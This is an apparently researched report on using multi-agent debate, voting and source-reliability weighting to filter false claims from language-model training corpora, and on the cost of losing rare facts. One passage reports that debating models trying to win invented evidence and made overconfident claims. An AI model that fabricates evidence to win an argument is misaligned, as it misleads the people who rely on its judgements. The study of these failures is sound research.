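In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tested debate without sides or a judge. Three copies of ChatGPT answered each question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. Accuracy on biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists rose from 66.0% for a single copy to 73.8%, and accuracy on MMLU exam questions rose from 63.9% to 71.1%.

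Du and colleagues suggest using the results of debate between copies of a model as training data. Debate improved accuracy partly because the copies tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of and leave them out. Such omissions make a chatbot's answer more accurate, but a corpus filter that worked this way would remove true facts that were rare in the models' training data.

Researchers have since tried many forms of debate between models. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no generally accepted definition of such debate. Each design combines about a dozen choices, such as which models see each other's answers and how the debate ends, and results are hard to compare when a paper doesn't state all of them.

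### Debaters who know more than the judge

In several early studies where debate helped judges, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people debated questions about a text, quoting from it to judges who had limited access to it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had models debate reading-comprehension questions for judges who couldn't read the passage. According to *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, accuracy in that study was 76% to 88%.

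Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate both when the debaters had information the judge lacked and when they did not. According to Qian's summary in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), debate beat direct question answering when the debaters could see an article hidden from the judge. Results on other tasks were mixed, and longer debates brought no significant benefit.

A corpus filter could create the same advantage by giving the debaters thousands of pages and the judge only the passages they quote. That might work well for the knuckle myth, which many pages discuss. The two pages about the village bridge are short enough for the judge to read, so the debaters would have nothing to add.

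### Debate compared with voting

Taking the most common answer from several models often improves accuracy, even if the models never communicate. To separate the effect of voting from that of communication, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks and compared a majority vote on the first answers with nine forms of debate.

| Model | Average accuracy of one copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
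|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting's lead with Qwen came entirely from arithmetic. On the other six benchmarks, voting and the best form of debate both averaged about 73%. On professional medicine questions, the most factual of the seven benchmarks, debate did slightly better than voting with Qwen and slightly worse with Llama.

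Choi and colleagues also explain mathematically why debate might add nothing. They treat a model's belief as a count of votes. Suppose a model starts with six votes for the right answer and four for the wrong one, a belief of 60%. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, so on average three are right. Its new belief is

(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 60%.

A particular debate can raise or lower belief in the right answer, but the average across debates stays the same. This assumes that models count answers without checking the arguments for them. If a debater could point to a document that settled the question, the right answer would have more influence and the average could rise. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

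Debate can also be less accurate than voting. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three models, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On everyday knowledge questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points compared with a vote on their first answers. On MMLU it lowered the accuracy of seven groups, in one case from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school mathematics it raised the accuracy of six groups. Models often abandoned a correct answer after reading a wrong one with a plausible explanation.

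These are small, older models, and some of the differences are within the margin of error. The results still give a developer reason to compare a debate filter with a vote, which takes less compute.

### Debaters who try to win or to agree

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, studied a task closer to filtering, in which models judged whether another model's response contained a mistake. They scored each method mainly on how many of the mistakes it found. For four of the six pairs tested, debaters who had to defend opposite sides scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone. When the debaters sought agreement, they scored close to the average of the two models' individual scores, because the stronger model often gave up a correct judgement.

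In the transcripts, debaters who were trying to win invented evidence and made overconfident claims, while those seeking agreement repeated each other. This may explain why neither version had a higher average score than the better single model. The only version that did instructed debaters to supply missing evidence and concede good points, and automatically checked their quotations against the source. A corpus filter could use the same quotation check with little computation. It would catch invented passages but miss real passages that make false claims.

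Strong disagreement in a transcript is also weak evidence that a claim is doubtful. Qian had recent models debate 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in every group, more than 90% of final answers matched the initial ones. Debates about facts may go differently, but the disagreement a filter measured could come from the tone of its instructions rather than from doubts about the claim.

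### Meta's experiment with faulty tables

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, a study by researchers at Meta, comes closer to testing a claim filter than the experiments above, although the task was cleaning tables instead of web text. The main test used 100 tables of US government data with deliberate errors, such as typing mistakes and missing values. One copy of Claude 4 Sonnet listed the cells with suspected errors, and a second copy, acting as critic, checked the list against the table for up to three rounds.

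| Measure | One model | Vote of five attempts | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cells that were really errors | 27.9% | 26.8% | 68.5% |
| Errors that the method flagged | 17.2% | 15.8% | 44.1% |
| F1, a score combining the two | 0.191 | 0.176 | 0.465 |
| Tokens per table | 4,539 | 12,519 | 28,558 |

Voting didn't help here because repeated attempts missed the same cells. Debate did much better because the critic could check each flagged cell against the table. But debate used more than six times as many tokens as a single model and still missed more than half of the errors. Nearly a third of the cells it flagged contained no error, so a filter with the same precision would delete true claims at that rate.

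The gains were smaller for other models. F1 rose by less than 0.08 for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent gain of 0.31 came from fixing badly formatted output, and the gain almost disappeared when the single model had clearer formatting instructions. For Claude, the gain fell to 0.10 on 15 tables with at least 10,000 rows.

Debate seemed to hurt performance when models had to write a series of cleaning steps. Scores fell for all four models in the first comparison, though none of the drops remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a later comparison with Claude, the drop was significant. Adding a critic that could only write text reduced the share of steps that targeted existing columns from 81.4% to 74.3%. In the transcripts, the first model accepted 95.3% of the critic's objections, and about half of the steps added during debate addressed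 problems that didn't exist.

Letting the critic run code on the table brought the share back to 81.7%. It rose to 86.7% when the first model also acted only on objections that cited specific data. A model with the same code tools but no separate critic scored 80.1%, so the improvement depended on both an independent critic and a way to check its objections.

Another result suggests how a filter might mishandle rare facts. In a task that involved filling in missing values, one critic's checklist included checking whether the proposed value already appeared in the table. This critic wrongly rejected 66.3% of valid answers, since a missing value need not appear anywhere else. A filter that checked whether a claim appears on another page would make the same mistake with any fact recorded only once.

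### How accurate a judge would have to be

The Meta researchers derive a condition for when debate helps. Let p_g be the chance that an output is already correct, p_c the chance that the critic judges it correctly, and p_r the chance that a detected error gets a correct repair. Debate helps if

(1 − p_g) × p_c × p_r > p_g × (1 − p_c).

The left side is the chance of fixing a wrong output, and the right side is the chance of making a correct one wrong. The researchers report that the condition predicts the direction of the effect in all nine of their tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because for most tasks they rated p_c only as "high" or "low", according to whether the critic could look up the answer.

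If a filter only deletes claims, p_r is 1, because deleting a false claim always removes the error. The condition then reduces to p_c > p_g, which means the judge's accuracy has to be higher than the share of claims that are already true. If 95% of claims are true, a judge that is right 90% of the time is not accurate enough. Out of 100,000 claims, it would remove 4,500 of the 5,000 false ones but also 9,500 true ones.

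Filtering would raise the text's accuracy from 95% to 99.4%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would call the filter a success. The condition gives equal weight to losing a true claim and keeping a false one, but under these assumptions the filter would be worthwhile only if keeping a false claim did more than about twice as much harm as losing a true one.

### Showing the judge a conflict

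A developer could resolve contradictions before the debate, for example by having the search program return only the best-supported claim. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, tested this idea on a shared memory of facts extracted from long conversations, which models used to answer questions. They planted 122 false facts that contradicted true ones and gave each a later date, so that a rule favouring recent information would select the false one.

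In one version, three debaters and a judge saw only the memory's top-ranked claim. In the other, they saw all the conflicting claims and who had made each one. Showing all the claims raised F1, which here measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct answer, from 0.116 to 0.456. Successful attacks fell from 22 to 7.

These figures depend on the system finding the contradictions. Khan and colleagues first limited each search to 40 stored facts, which left out about three-quarters of the planted contradictions. Under that limit, showing the conflict raised F1 by only 0.084 on the questions with planted falsehoods. The larger improvement came after they raised the limit to 200. Gathering evidence may therefore matter as much in a corpus filter as the debate itself.

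A trust gate, which scored new facts before storing them, lowered F1 by 0.075. Part of the score depended on whether the people, places and things in a claim were already in memory, which was true for every planted answer but only 53% of the true ones. The gate therefore scored a false claim about familiar things higher than the first mention of something true. It rejected only three items and caused most of the harm by marking existing facts as out of date.

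The experiment measured answers drawn from a memory, not what a model learns in training. But if the village appeared nowhere else in the corpus, a filter with a similar gate would probably reject the bridge's date before any debate.

### Debate without evidence

Chen and colleagues treat a debater's message m much like a source's vote under the log-odds rule. To the judge's log-odds that the claim is true, it adds

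log[P(m | claim true) / P(m | claim false)].

If a debater would say the same thing whether or not a claim was true, the message gives no evidence about the claim. This is likely to happen when, for example, a single page is the only evidence for a bridge's date. The defender cites the page, and the attacker says that a single page could be wrong. They could make the same arguments whether the bridge dated from 1911 or 1921.

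A judge that began with a probability of 70% should therefore end with 70%. If the developer keeps claims above 60%, the filter keeps all such dates, including the wrong ones. If the cut-off is 80%, it deletes them all. In both cases the debate makes no difference. A real judge might do worse by favoring whichever debater sounded more confident. It would be safer to let the judge report that there is no evidence either way, and to have the filter then leave the claim's weight unchanged.

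### Models that share a mistake

Models may also agree on a falsehood because they learned it from the same pages. Suppose each of five models has a 20% chance of accepting a false claim. If their errors are independent, a majority will accept it 5.8% of the time. If they always make the same errors because they learned from the same pages, all five will accept it 20% of the time, and adding more such models won't help.

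There is some evidence that different models make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues calculated how many errors a pair of models could avoid if a perfect judge settled every disagreement correctly. The reduction ranged from 18% to 77%, and was larger for models from different companies. A debate that only settled disagreements between two models could not do better than this on the same task, and real judges do much worse. The task also involved mistakes in a model's written response, which a careful reader can often find. Models from different companies are more likely to repeat the same popular myth than to share mistakes of this kind, because much of their training text comes from the same web pages.

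Assigning sides reduces this problem. A model that believes the knuckle myth but is assigned to attack it can still search for pages that deny it and quote them to the judge. A vote would never bring up those pages. But the judge may believe the myth too, and Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs planted by fine-tuning often survived another model's arguments. Before filtering, a developer could test for this by running debates on known myths and counting how often the judge's answer changes.

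### Training on data that debate has checked

In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) used debate to check training data for classifiers that detect when a chatbot breaks a rule, such as never disclosing an employee's location. A model wrote examples and labelled each one as following or breaking the rule. An advocate then defended the label to two judges. An example entered the training set only if both judges accepted its label within two rounds. If they rejected it, the model rewrote the example and tried again.

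On a test set assembled by people, a classifier trained on the examples checked through debate was 85% accurate. Accuracy was 58% without any checking, and 53% when a single model reviewed and revised its own examples. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the debate itself, since two judges voting separately might also have caught many bad labels. The judges also had the rule and the whole example in front of them, so they didn't have to know whether any statement about the outside world was true.

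Neither *BARRED* nor the Meta study trained a general language model on filtered text and then tested its factual accuracy. Researchers could train the same model on four versions of one corpus, filtered respectively by debate, a single judge, a vote and random deletion. They would ask each model about popular myths and about facts that appear on only one or two pages. Results from the random-deletion version would show how much harm comes from having less text. The questions about rare facts would help identify what the debate filter had wrongly removed.

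### The cost of debating a corpus

If a 1,000-token document contains ten claims and each debate uses 5,000 tokens, debating each claim once takes 50,000 tokens, or 50 times the length of the document. At that ratio, filtering a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix would take about 297 trillion tokens.

Token counts somewhat overstate the computation needed because, as a rule of thumb, processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training a model of the same size on it. Filtering with debaters as large as the model being trained would therefore take about 17 times as much computation as the training itself. Debaters a tenth of the size would reduce this to about 1.7 times, but they would probably judge less well.

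Debating each distinct claim only once would save many tokens on popular subjects. If 5,000 pages repeat the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, one debate uses 5,000 tokens, while debating it separately for each page would use 25 million. This saves nothing on a claim that appears on only one page, so most of the remaining tokens would go to obscure claims, for which debate is least informative.

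A developer could also debate a sample of claims from each source and use the results to estimate how reliable the source is. With 100 claims, the estimate for a source that is right 90% of the time would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. This would take 500,000 tokens per source, or 2.8 trillion tokens for the 5.6 million websites that Google's Knowledge-Based Trust could score, which is less than 1% of the tokens needed to debate every claim. However, a larger sample wouldn't correct mistakes that the judge shared with the sources. Many small sites also don't contain 100 claims. And because the method would rate whole sites, it would have all the drawbacks of source weighting.

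A third option is to run a cheap first check and debate only the claims it flags as suspicious. This saves money, and it makes the debate more useful because false claims are more common among the claims debated. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 claims are false, that the first check flags 4,000 of these along with 4,000 true ones, and that the judge is again right 90% of the time.

| Method | Debates | False claims removed | True claims removed |
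|---|---|---|---|
| Debate every claim | 100,000 | 4,500 | 9,500 |
| Debate flagged claims only | 8,000 | 3,600 | 400 |

The first check reduces the number of tokens used in debate from 50 times the size of the corpus to four times. If the check uses 200 tokens per claim, it adds another two times the size of the corpus. It also misses 1,000 false claims, which are then never debated. These figures are probably optimistic, because suspicious claims are likely to be harder to judge than average ones.

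The effect on rare facts depends on which claims the first check flags. If it flags claims that contradict other pages, it won't flag the bridge's date, because both pages give 1911. A check for claims that a model rates as improbable will tend to flag obscure facts, true or false, and send them to a debate in which neither side has much evidence.

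## Why thinly documented subjects are the hard case

A subject is thinly documented if only a few independent documents discuss it. Copies don't count, because they provide no corroboration, but each one gives the model another exposure to a fact. When coverage is thin, a model may not learn a fact and, separately, a filter may be unable to check it.

### Three thinly documented facts

The table describes three invented examples. In the third, one case report gives the age at which a disease usually begins, and 39 health websites have copied it.

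| Fact | Pages in the corpus | Independent documents | Who knows it | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word for "ice" in a language with 20,000 speakers | 3 | 3 | Every speaker | Plain |
| The year a village rebuilt its footbridge | 2 | 2, unless one copied the other | Some villagers | Clumsy |
| The usual age at which a rare disease begins | 40 | 1 | A few specialists | Polished |

A thinly documented subject can still be widely known. Every speaker of the small language knows the word for "ice", but hardly anyone has published it. The pages that do exist can also be well written, and those about the disease would probably pass a quality filter. Counting pages would be misleading because the disease would look like the best documented of the three.

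Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia's 2026 survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, lists domain-specific, cultural and temporal knowledge among the kinds that models still handle badly. Knowledge of the disease is domain-specific, and knowledge of the small language is cultural.

Researchers usually measure something simpler than the number of independent documents about a subject. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, used monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page, a measure of public interest. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted documents in the training corpus. That is closer to the number of independent documents, but it doesn't separate copies from independent accounts.

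### Recall rises with the number of documents

For each quiz question, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models whose training data was public. The largest, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

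The counts overstate how many documents state the fact. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Ten matching documents may therefore include only about three that state the fact.

The evidence suggests that questions about rare subjects are not inherently harder. People who could see the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents. The researchers suggest that this is because these questions are often simpler and Wikipedia articles about rare subjects are shorter.

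To test cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, then trained another after removing every matching document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had usually got those wrong too.

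Small-scale tests of filters can miss the loss of rare facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn rare facts from natural text alone, so the researchers added synthetic text. A developer who tested a filter on models that small would see few rare facts lost, since the models would have learned few of them in the first place. Deleting both bridge pages would probably have done no measurable harm to a model of that size, but it could still harm a larger model that could have learned the date.

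Collecting more web text may not help much with rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora that different groups had assembled and found that they covered much the same subjects. The rank correlations between the corpora's document counts for each question were 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean the questions fell in the same order in every corpus.

Larger models didn't seem to help much either. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models ranging from 6 billion parameters to a version of GPT-3 correctly answered between 15% and 19% of the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions. Even those scores may overstate how much the models had learned, because they could sometimes guess an answer, such as a person's country, from the name in the question. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that good accuracy on rare questions might require a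 quadrillion parameters.

### What newer models recall

More recent results are better for large models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad ones with millions of published works to narrow ones with fewer than 50. A program scored each reference from 0 to 1 by checking its title, authors, year and other details.

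For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the scores roughly followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. P and S together explained 60% of the variation in scores.

In the middle of this curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.22 for Meta's Llama models, while a tenfold increase in the number of works raised it by about 0.08 across all the model families. By these figures, a model ten times larger can make up for having about 600 times fewer works. Near the bottom of the curve, changes in either quantity have little effect, and the smallest models mostly invent references. If all the models tested on PopQA were still near the bottom for its rarest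 subjects, that may explain why larger models seemed to help so little with those questions.

Smith and colleagues suggest that rare facts suffer from interference. A model stores more concepts than it has separate directions for, so their representations overlap. Frequent concepts produce a stronger signal, and larger models have less background noise. The researchers present this explanation as consistent with their results but not proven by them.

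The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of rarity. A model asked for ten references on a broad topic can choose the ten most famous works out of millions. On a topic with fewer than 50 works, it has to name more than a fifth of everything published.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail on rare facts because they never stored them or because they can't retrieve them. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the text leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the fact, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, using two wordings in each direction (for example, which band first played at a certain club, and where that band first played).

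GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without writing out their reasoning before answering. Models stored popular facts at a rate only a few percentage points higher than less popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

These results concern little-read subjects more than thinly documented ones. Developers favour Wikipedia, and many other sites repeat it, so a model may be trained dozens of times on a fact from an unpopular Wikipedia page, but at most twice on the date of the village bridge. Calderon and colleagues therefore provide no estimate of how often a current model would store that date. But if newer models store more of what appears on only a few ordinary pages, wrongly deleting such pages does more harm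 than it did in 2022.

Two other studies confirm that rarity still matters. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B contained a much lower share of correct claims when the person was rare in the data. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy also depends on how often the name used in a question appears, though the subject's overall frequency generally matters more. This could further disadvantage small languages, because if a village has one name in the local language and another in the national one, its mentions are split between the two names.

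Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RPDR* that users who get bad answers about rare subjects stop asking about them, which leaves developers with even less data on those subjects.

### Facts that appear only once

Researchers observe a relationship between frequency and accuracy. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* derives part of it mathematically for arbitrary facts, which are facts that can't be worked out from other facts. A person's birthday is arbitrary in this sense, unlike the answer to a sum.

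The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Ann's, three give Ben's, and Cara, Dev and Eli have one each. If we set aside each statement in turn, only Cara's, Dev's and Eli's are about somebody who doesn't appear in the other nine. The estimated chance that the next statement will be about somebody new is therefore 3/10, the share of statements about a person who appears only once.

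A model that predicts this kind of text well has to assign about 30% of its probability to birthdays of people who don't appear in the corpus. For each of these people, only one of 365 dates is correct, and the corpus gives no information about which. When the model generates text freely, nearly all the statements that make up that 30% will be false, even if all ten statements in the corpus are true.

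Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions. They showed that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that answer a question no other example answers. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the total probability the model gives to all answers it rates as more likely than 1/E with those answers' share of the training text.

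With 100 million examples and s = 20%, the floor is 18% minus δ. With 1 million examples, it is 8% minus δ. For a corpus of ten statements, the formula gives no useful floor. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to s, so the floor can't be raised much.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The correct answer to each question is random and independent of all the others.
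- Every answer in the training data is either correct or an admission of not knowing, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- Users ask each question as often as it comes up in the training data.
- The model is well calibrated, or else δ lowers the floor.

Pretraining tends to satisfy the last assumption. If δ were large, the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities, so training should remove most of the discrepancy. Developers can deliberately break the assumption in post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered from a database and otherwise said it didn't know would never fabricate. They therefore say that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which come straight from pretraining.

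The first assumption fits the date of the bridge better than it fits the other two examples. The word for "ice" may resemble the word in a related language, so a model could do better than a random guess. The disease may begin at a similar age to related diseases. That age also appears on 40 pages, so it isn't a fact seen only once, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for it. A model could learn the age well, but if the original case report was wrong, the model would learn the wrong age equally well.

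The theorem doesn't explain every failure on rare facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that the title of a research paper usually appears several times, in catalogues and on university websites, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. The models Smith and colleagues tested still produced false references. Limited capacity may be one reason, which would fit their finding that larger models did better.

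A lower share of once-seen facts is also not always an improvement. A filter that deleted the statements about Cara, Dev and Eli would reduce both s, now 30%, and the floor to zero. But people would still ask when Cara was born, and the model would have no data from which to learn the answer. The floor would no longer apply to these questions, because they would no longer match the training data. If a filter deletes only one of two independent pages that give a bridge's date, s rises, because the date then appears only once.

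### Testing the theorem by repeating examples

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts seen only once in training affects fabrication. Their simplest models learned lists of film facts, such as actor, director and year, and predicted each item only from the one before it. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The fabrication rate stayed below the share of once-seen facts because the models also became less well calibrated.

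They then fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, facts that appeared only once led to more fabrication. In one experiment, where about 28% of the facts appeared once, they trained a small model called T5 normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. This reduced fabrication by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

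The timing had the opposite effect on the two GPT-2 models. Repeating examples late in training increased fabrication, while repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%. Most current chatbots have an architecture closer to GPT-2 than to T5, so the smaller reduction is probably a better estimate for them. Repeating examples both early and late brought no improvement in any of the four models.

The repetition didn't teach the models rare facts. Miao and Kearns chose the repeated examples at random and measured fabrication when the models wrote biographies freely. They attribute the result to the models becoming overconfident about the repeated examples and writing about them more often, which left less probability for poorly learned facts. This effect wouldn't help a user who asks about a particular village. Miao and Kearns expect that repeating the once-seen facts instead would work better,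 but did not test this.

Source-quality weighting also repeats selected text, so it might reduce fabrication in the same way, even on subjects the trusted sources don't cover. The model would invent less because it wrote less about those subjects. A developer who measured only fabrication in free writing could mistake the reduction for better knowledge of rare facts.

### Judging a source from three claims

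If only one page gives the year a bridge was built, a filter has to judge the page by the reliability of its source, but a small source seldom makes enough checkable claims to estimate that reliability. *Open Knowledge Enrichment for Long-tail Entities* (2020) describes the same difficulty in building fact databases, where poor estimates of small sources' reliability make fact-checking less accurate.

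A source's score can also be a poor guide to its claims about rarely covered subjects. According to *SmartMTD* (2017), a source gets a smaller penalty for a false value on such a subject than on a popular one, and there is less evidence for judging which value is true.

Suppose a developer can check only three of a parish website's claims. If all three are correct, the site's measured accuracy is 100%, and the log-odds rule gives it an infinite weight. If all three are wrong, the weight is minus infinity. Three checks are too few to justify either weight.

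The usual repair is to start from a prior, an estimate of the source's accuracy before any of its claims have a verdict. A Beta(8, 2) prior treats every source as if the developer had already seen it get eight claims right and two wrong. If k of n checked claims are correct, the estimate becomes

(8 + k)/(10 + n).

This pulls small sources towards the starting value of 0.80, an effect called shrinkage. The table shows how much less it affects a source with 300 checked claims.

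| Correct claims | Estimated accuracy | 95% range | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 11/13, or 0.85 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 1.70 |
| 0 of 3 | 8/13, or 0.62 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 300 of 300 | 308/310, or 0.99 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 5.04 |
| 0 of 300 | 8/310, or 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | −3.63 |

Three checks aren't enough to reliably distinguish a good small source from a bad one. The ranges for the first two sources overlap, although one got everything right and the other got everything wrong.

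Any cut-off will then lead to mistakes. If the developer keeps sources with an estimate of at least 0.9, a source needs ten correct claims in a row to pass, and at 0.95 it needs 30. A parish website with three checkable claims would fail either test even if it had never made a mistake. At a cut-off of 0.6, a source that got all three claims wrong would pass.

The prior is also a guess. A Beta(80, 20) prior starts from the same accuracy of 0.80 but counts for ten times as much evidence. With that prior, three correct claims give an estimate of 0.81 and three wrong ones give 0.78, so the checks barely change the estimate. If the developer bases the prior on large websites, the prior will also be wrong for small ones as a group whenever their typical accuracy is different.

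### Confidence-aware truth discovery

*A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) proposed a method that doesn't need such a prior. Small sources were common in its datasets. One contained 1.37 million claims about people's lives from about 608,000 sources, mostly individual Wikipedia editors, an average of just over two claims each.

In a dataset of city populations, Li and colleagues removed every source that made less than 1% as many claims as the largest source. This discarded 21% of the claims and left 12% of the population figures with no source. The estimates also became less accurate as the researchers removed more sources.

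Their method measures the variance of each source's errors, which is large if the source is often far from the truth. It first takes a rough answer to each question, such as the median of all the claims, and calculates how far the source's claims are from these answers. It then finds a 95% confidence interval for the source's error variance and assumes the worst value in that interval. The worst value is

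u² = (sum of squared errors)/χ²,

where χ² is a number from a standard statistical table that depends on how many claims the source made. It is about 163 for 200 claims but only 0.05 for two, so u² is far larger for a source with little evidence. The source's weight is proportional to 1/u².

Li and colleagues illustrate this with four sources.

| Source | Claims | Measured variance | Worst plausible variance | Weight from measured variance | Weight from worst variance |
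|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.484 | 0.939 |
| B | 200 | 3 | 3.69 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 3.95 | 0.484 | 0.029 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 118.49 | 0.016 | 0.001 |

Sources A and C have the same measured variance, but C has made only two claims. The cautious rule gives C slightly less weight than B, which has made 200 rather inaccurate claims.

The method had the lowest error rate on all three numerical datasets in the study. For city populations, 14.2% of its answers were wrong, compared with 15.7% for the best alternative. For distances along indoor hallways, the figures were 12.4% and 17.8%. On the biographical data they were 3.61% and 3.66%, and a simple vote also had a 3.66% error rate.

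This method protects well-covered answers from unreliable small sources but does much less for subjects that only small sources cover. In truth discovery, a source's weight matters only relative to the weights of other sources on the same question. If the two bridge pages had source C's weight, the method would still return 1911, because no other page gives a date. But if a developer used the same numbers as training weights, each bridge page would count about 1/32 as much as a page from source A, and the model would probably never learn the date. The low weight reflects a lack of evidence about the source, but in training it has the same effect as evidence that the source is bad.

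Li and colleagues also assume that sources don't copy from one another. If each of the 40 pages about the rare disease came from a source like C, their combined weight of 1.17 would exceed source A's 0.94, even if A was right and all 40 pages relied on a single case report that was wrong.

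## What removal costs and how to limit it

A filter can estimate how likely a claim is to be false, but a developer still has to decide what probability justifies deleting it. Let C_f be the cost of the model learning a falsehood and C_t the cost of losing a truth. If a claim is false with probability p, keeping it has an expected cost of p × C_f, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_t. Dropping the claim is cheaper if

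p > C_t/(C_t + C_f).

If keeping a false claim is as bad as removing a true one, the developer should remove claims that are more likely to be false than true. If keeping a false claim is nine times as bad, the developer should remove any claim with more than a 10% chance of being false.

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 claims are false, and that a filter catches 80% of the false claims while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. It flags 160 false claims and 980 true ones. Only 14% of the flagged claims are false, so deleting them all makes sense only if learning a false claim does at least six times as much harm as losing a true one.

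On niche subjects, the same filter might wrongly flag 40% of the true claims because it has less evidence. It would then remove 3,920 true claims along with the same 160 false ones, so less than 4% of the flagged claims would be false. For removal to be worthwhile, learning a false claim would have to do about 25 times as much harm as losing a true one.

Applied properly, the rule would keep most of those 3,920 claims. If the only evidence about a claim is that 2% of claims are false, the filter should estimate a 2% chance that the claim is false, well below a 10% threshold. The filter would flag the claim only if it counted missing evidence as a sign of falsehood.

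These figures count claims, and the model's answers may change less. A myth deleted from one page may survive on others, and the model might never have learned a fact that appeared only once.

### Removing a subject on purpose

Two studies from 2025 deleted text about dangerous subjects from training data, targeting knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They show what a model loses when a filter removes informative text, but not how well a filter can identify false claims, because they didn't target falsehoods.

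In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the stricter version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared almost half of them.

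Both versions greatly reduced knowledge of the removed subject. The filtered models scored near chance on a test that scored each possible answer separately instead of listing the options together. The researchers saw no clear overall decline in other subjects. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, reports slight drops on MMLU with the stricter filter. It also says that because deleting about a tenth of the data had little effect, the researchers think filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

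That conclusion may suit dangerous knowledge, but it is harder to apply to rare facts. The general benchmarks covered common sense, reading and exam subjects, so they would not have detected the loss of a rare fact such as the date of a village bridge. The experiment also shows that a filter can remove most of a model's knowledge of one subject while barely changing its general scores, so a developer who watched only those scores could miss the loss.

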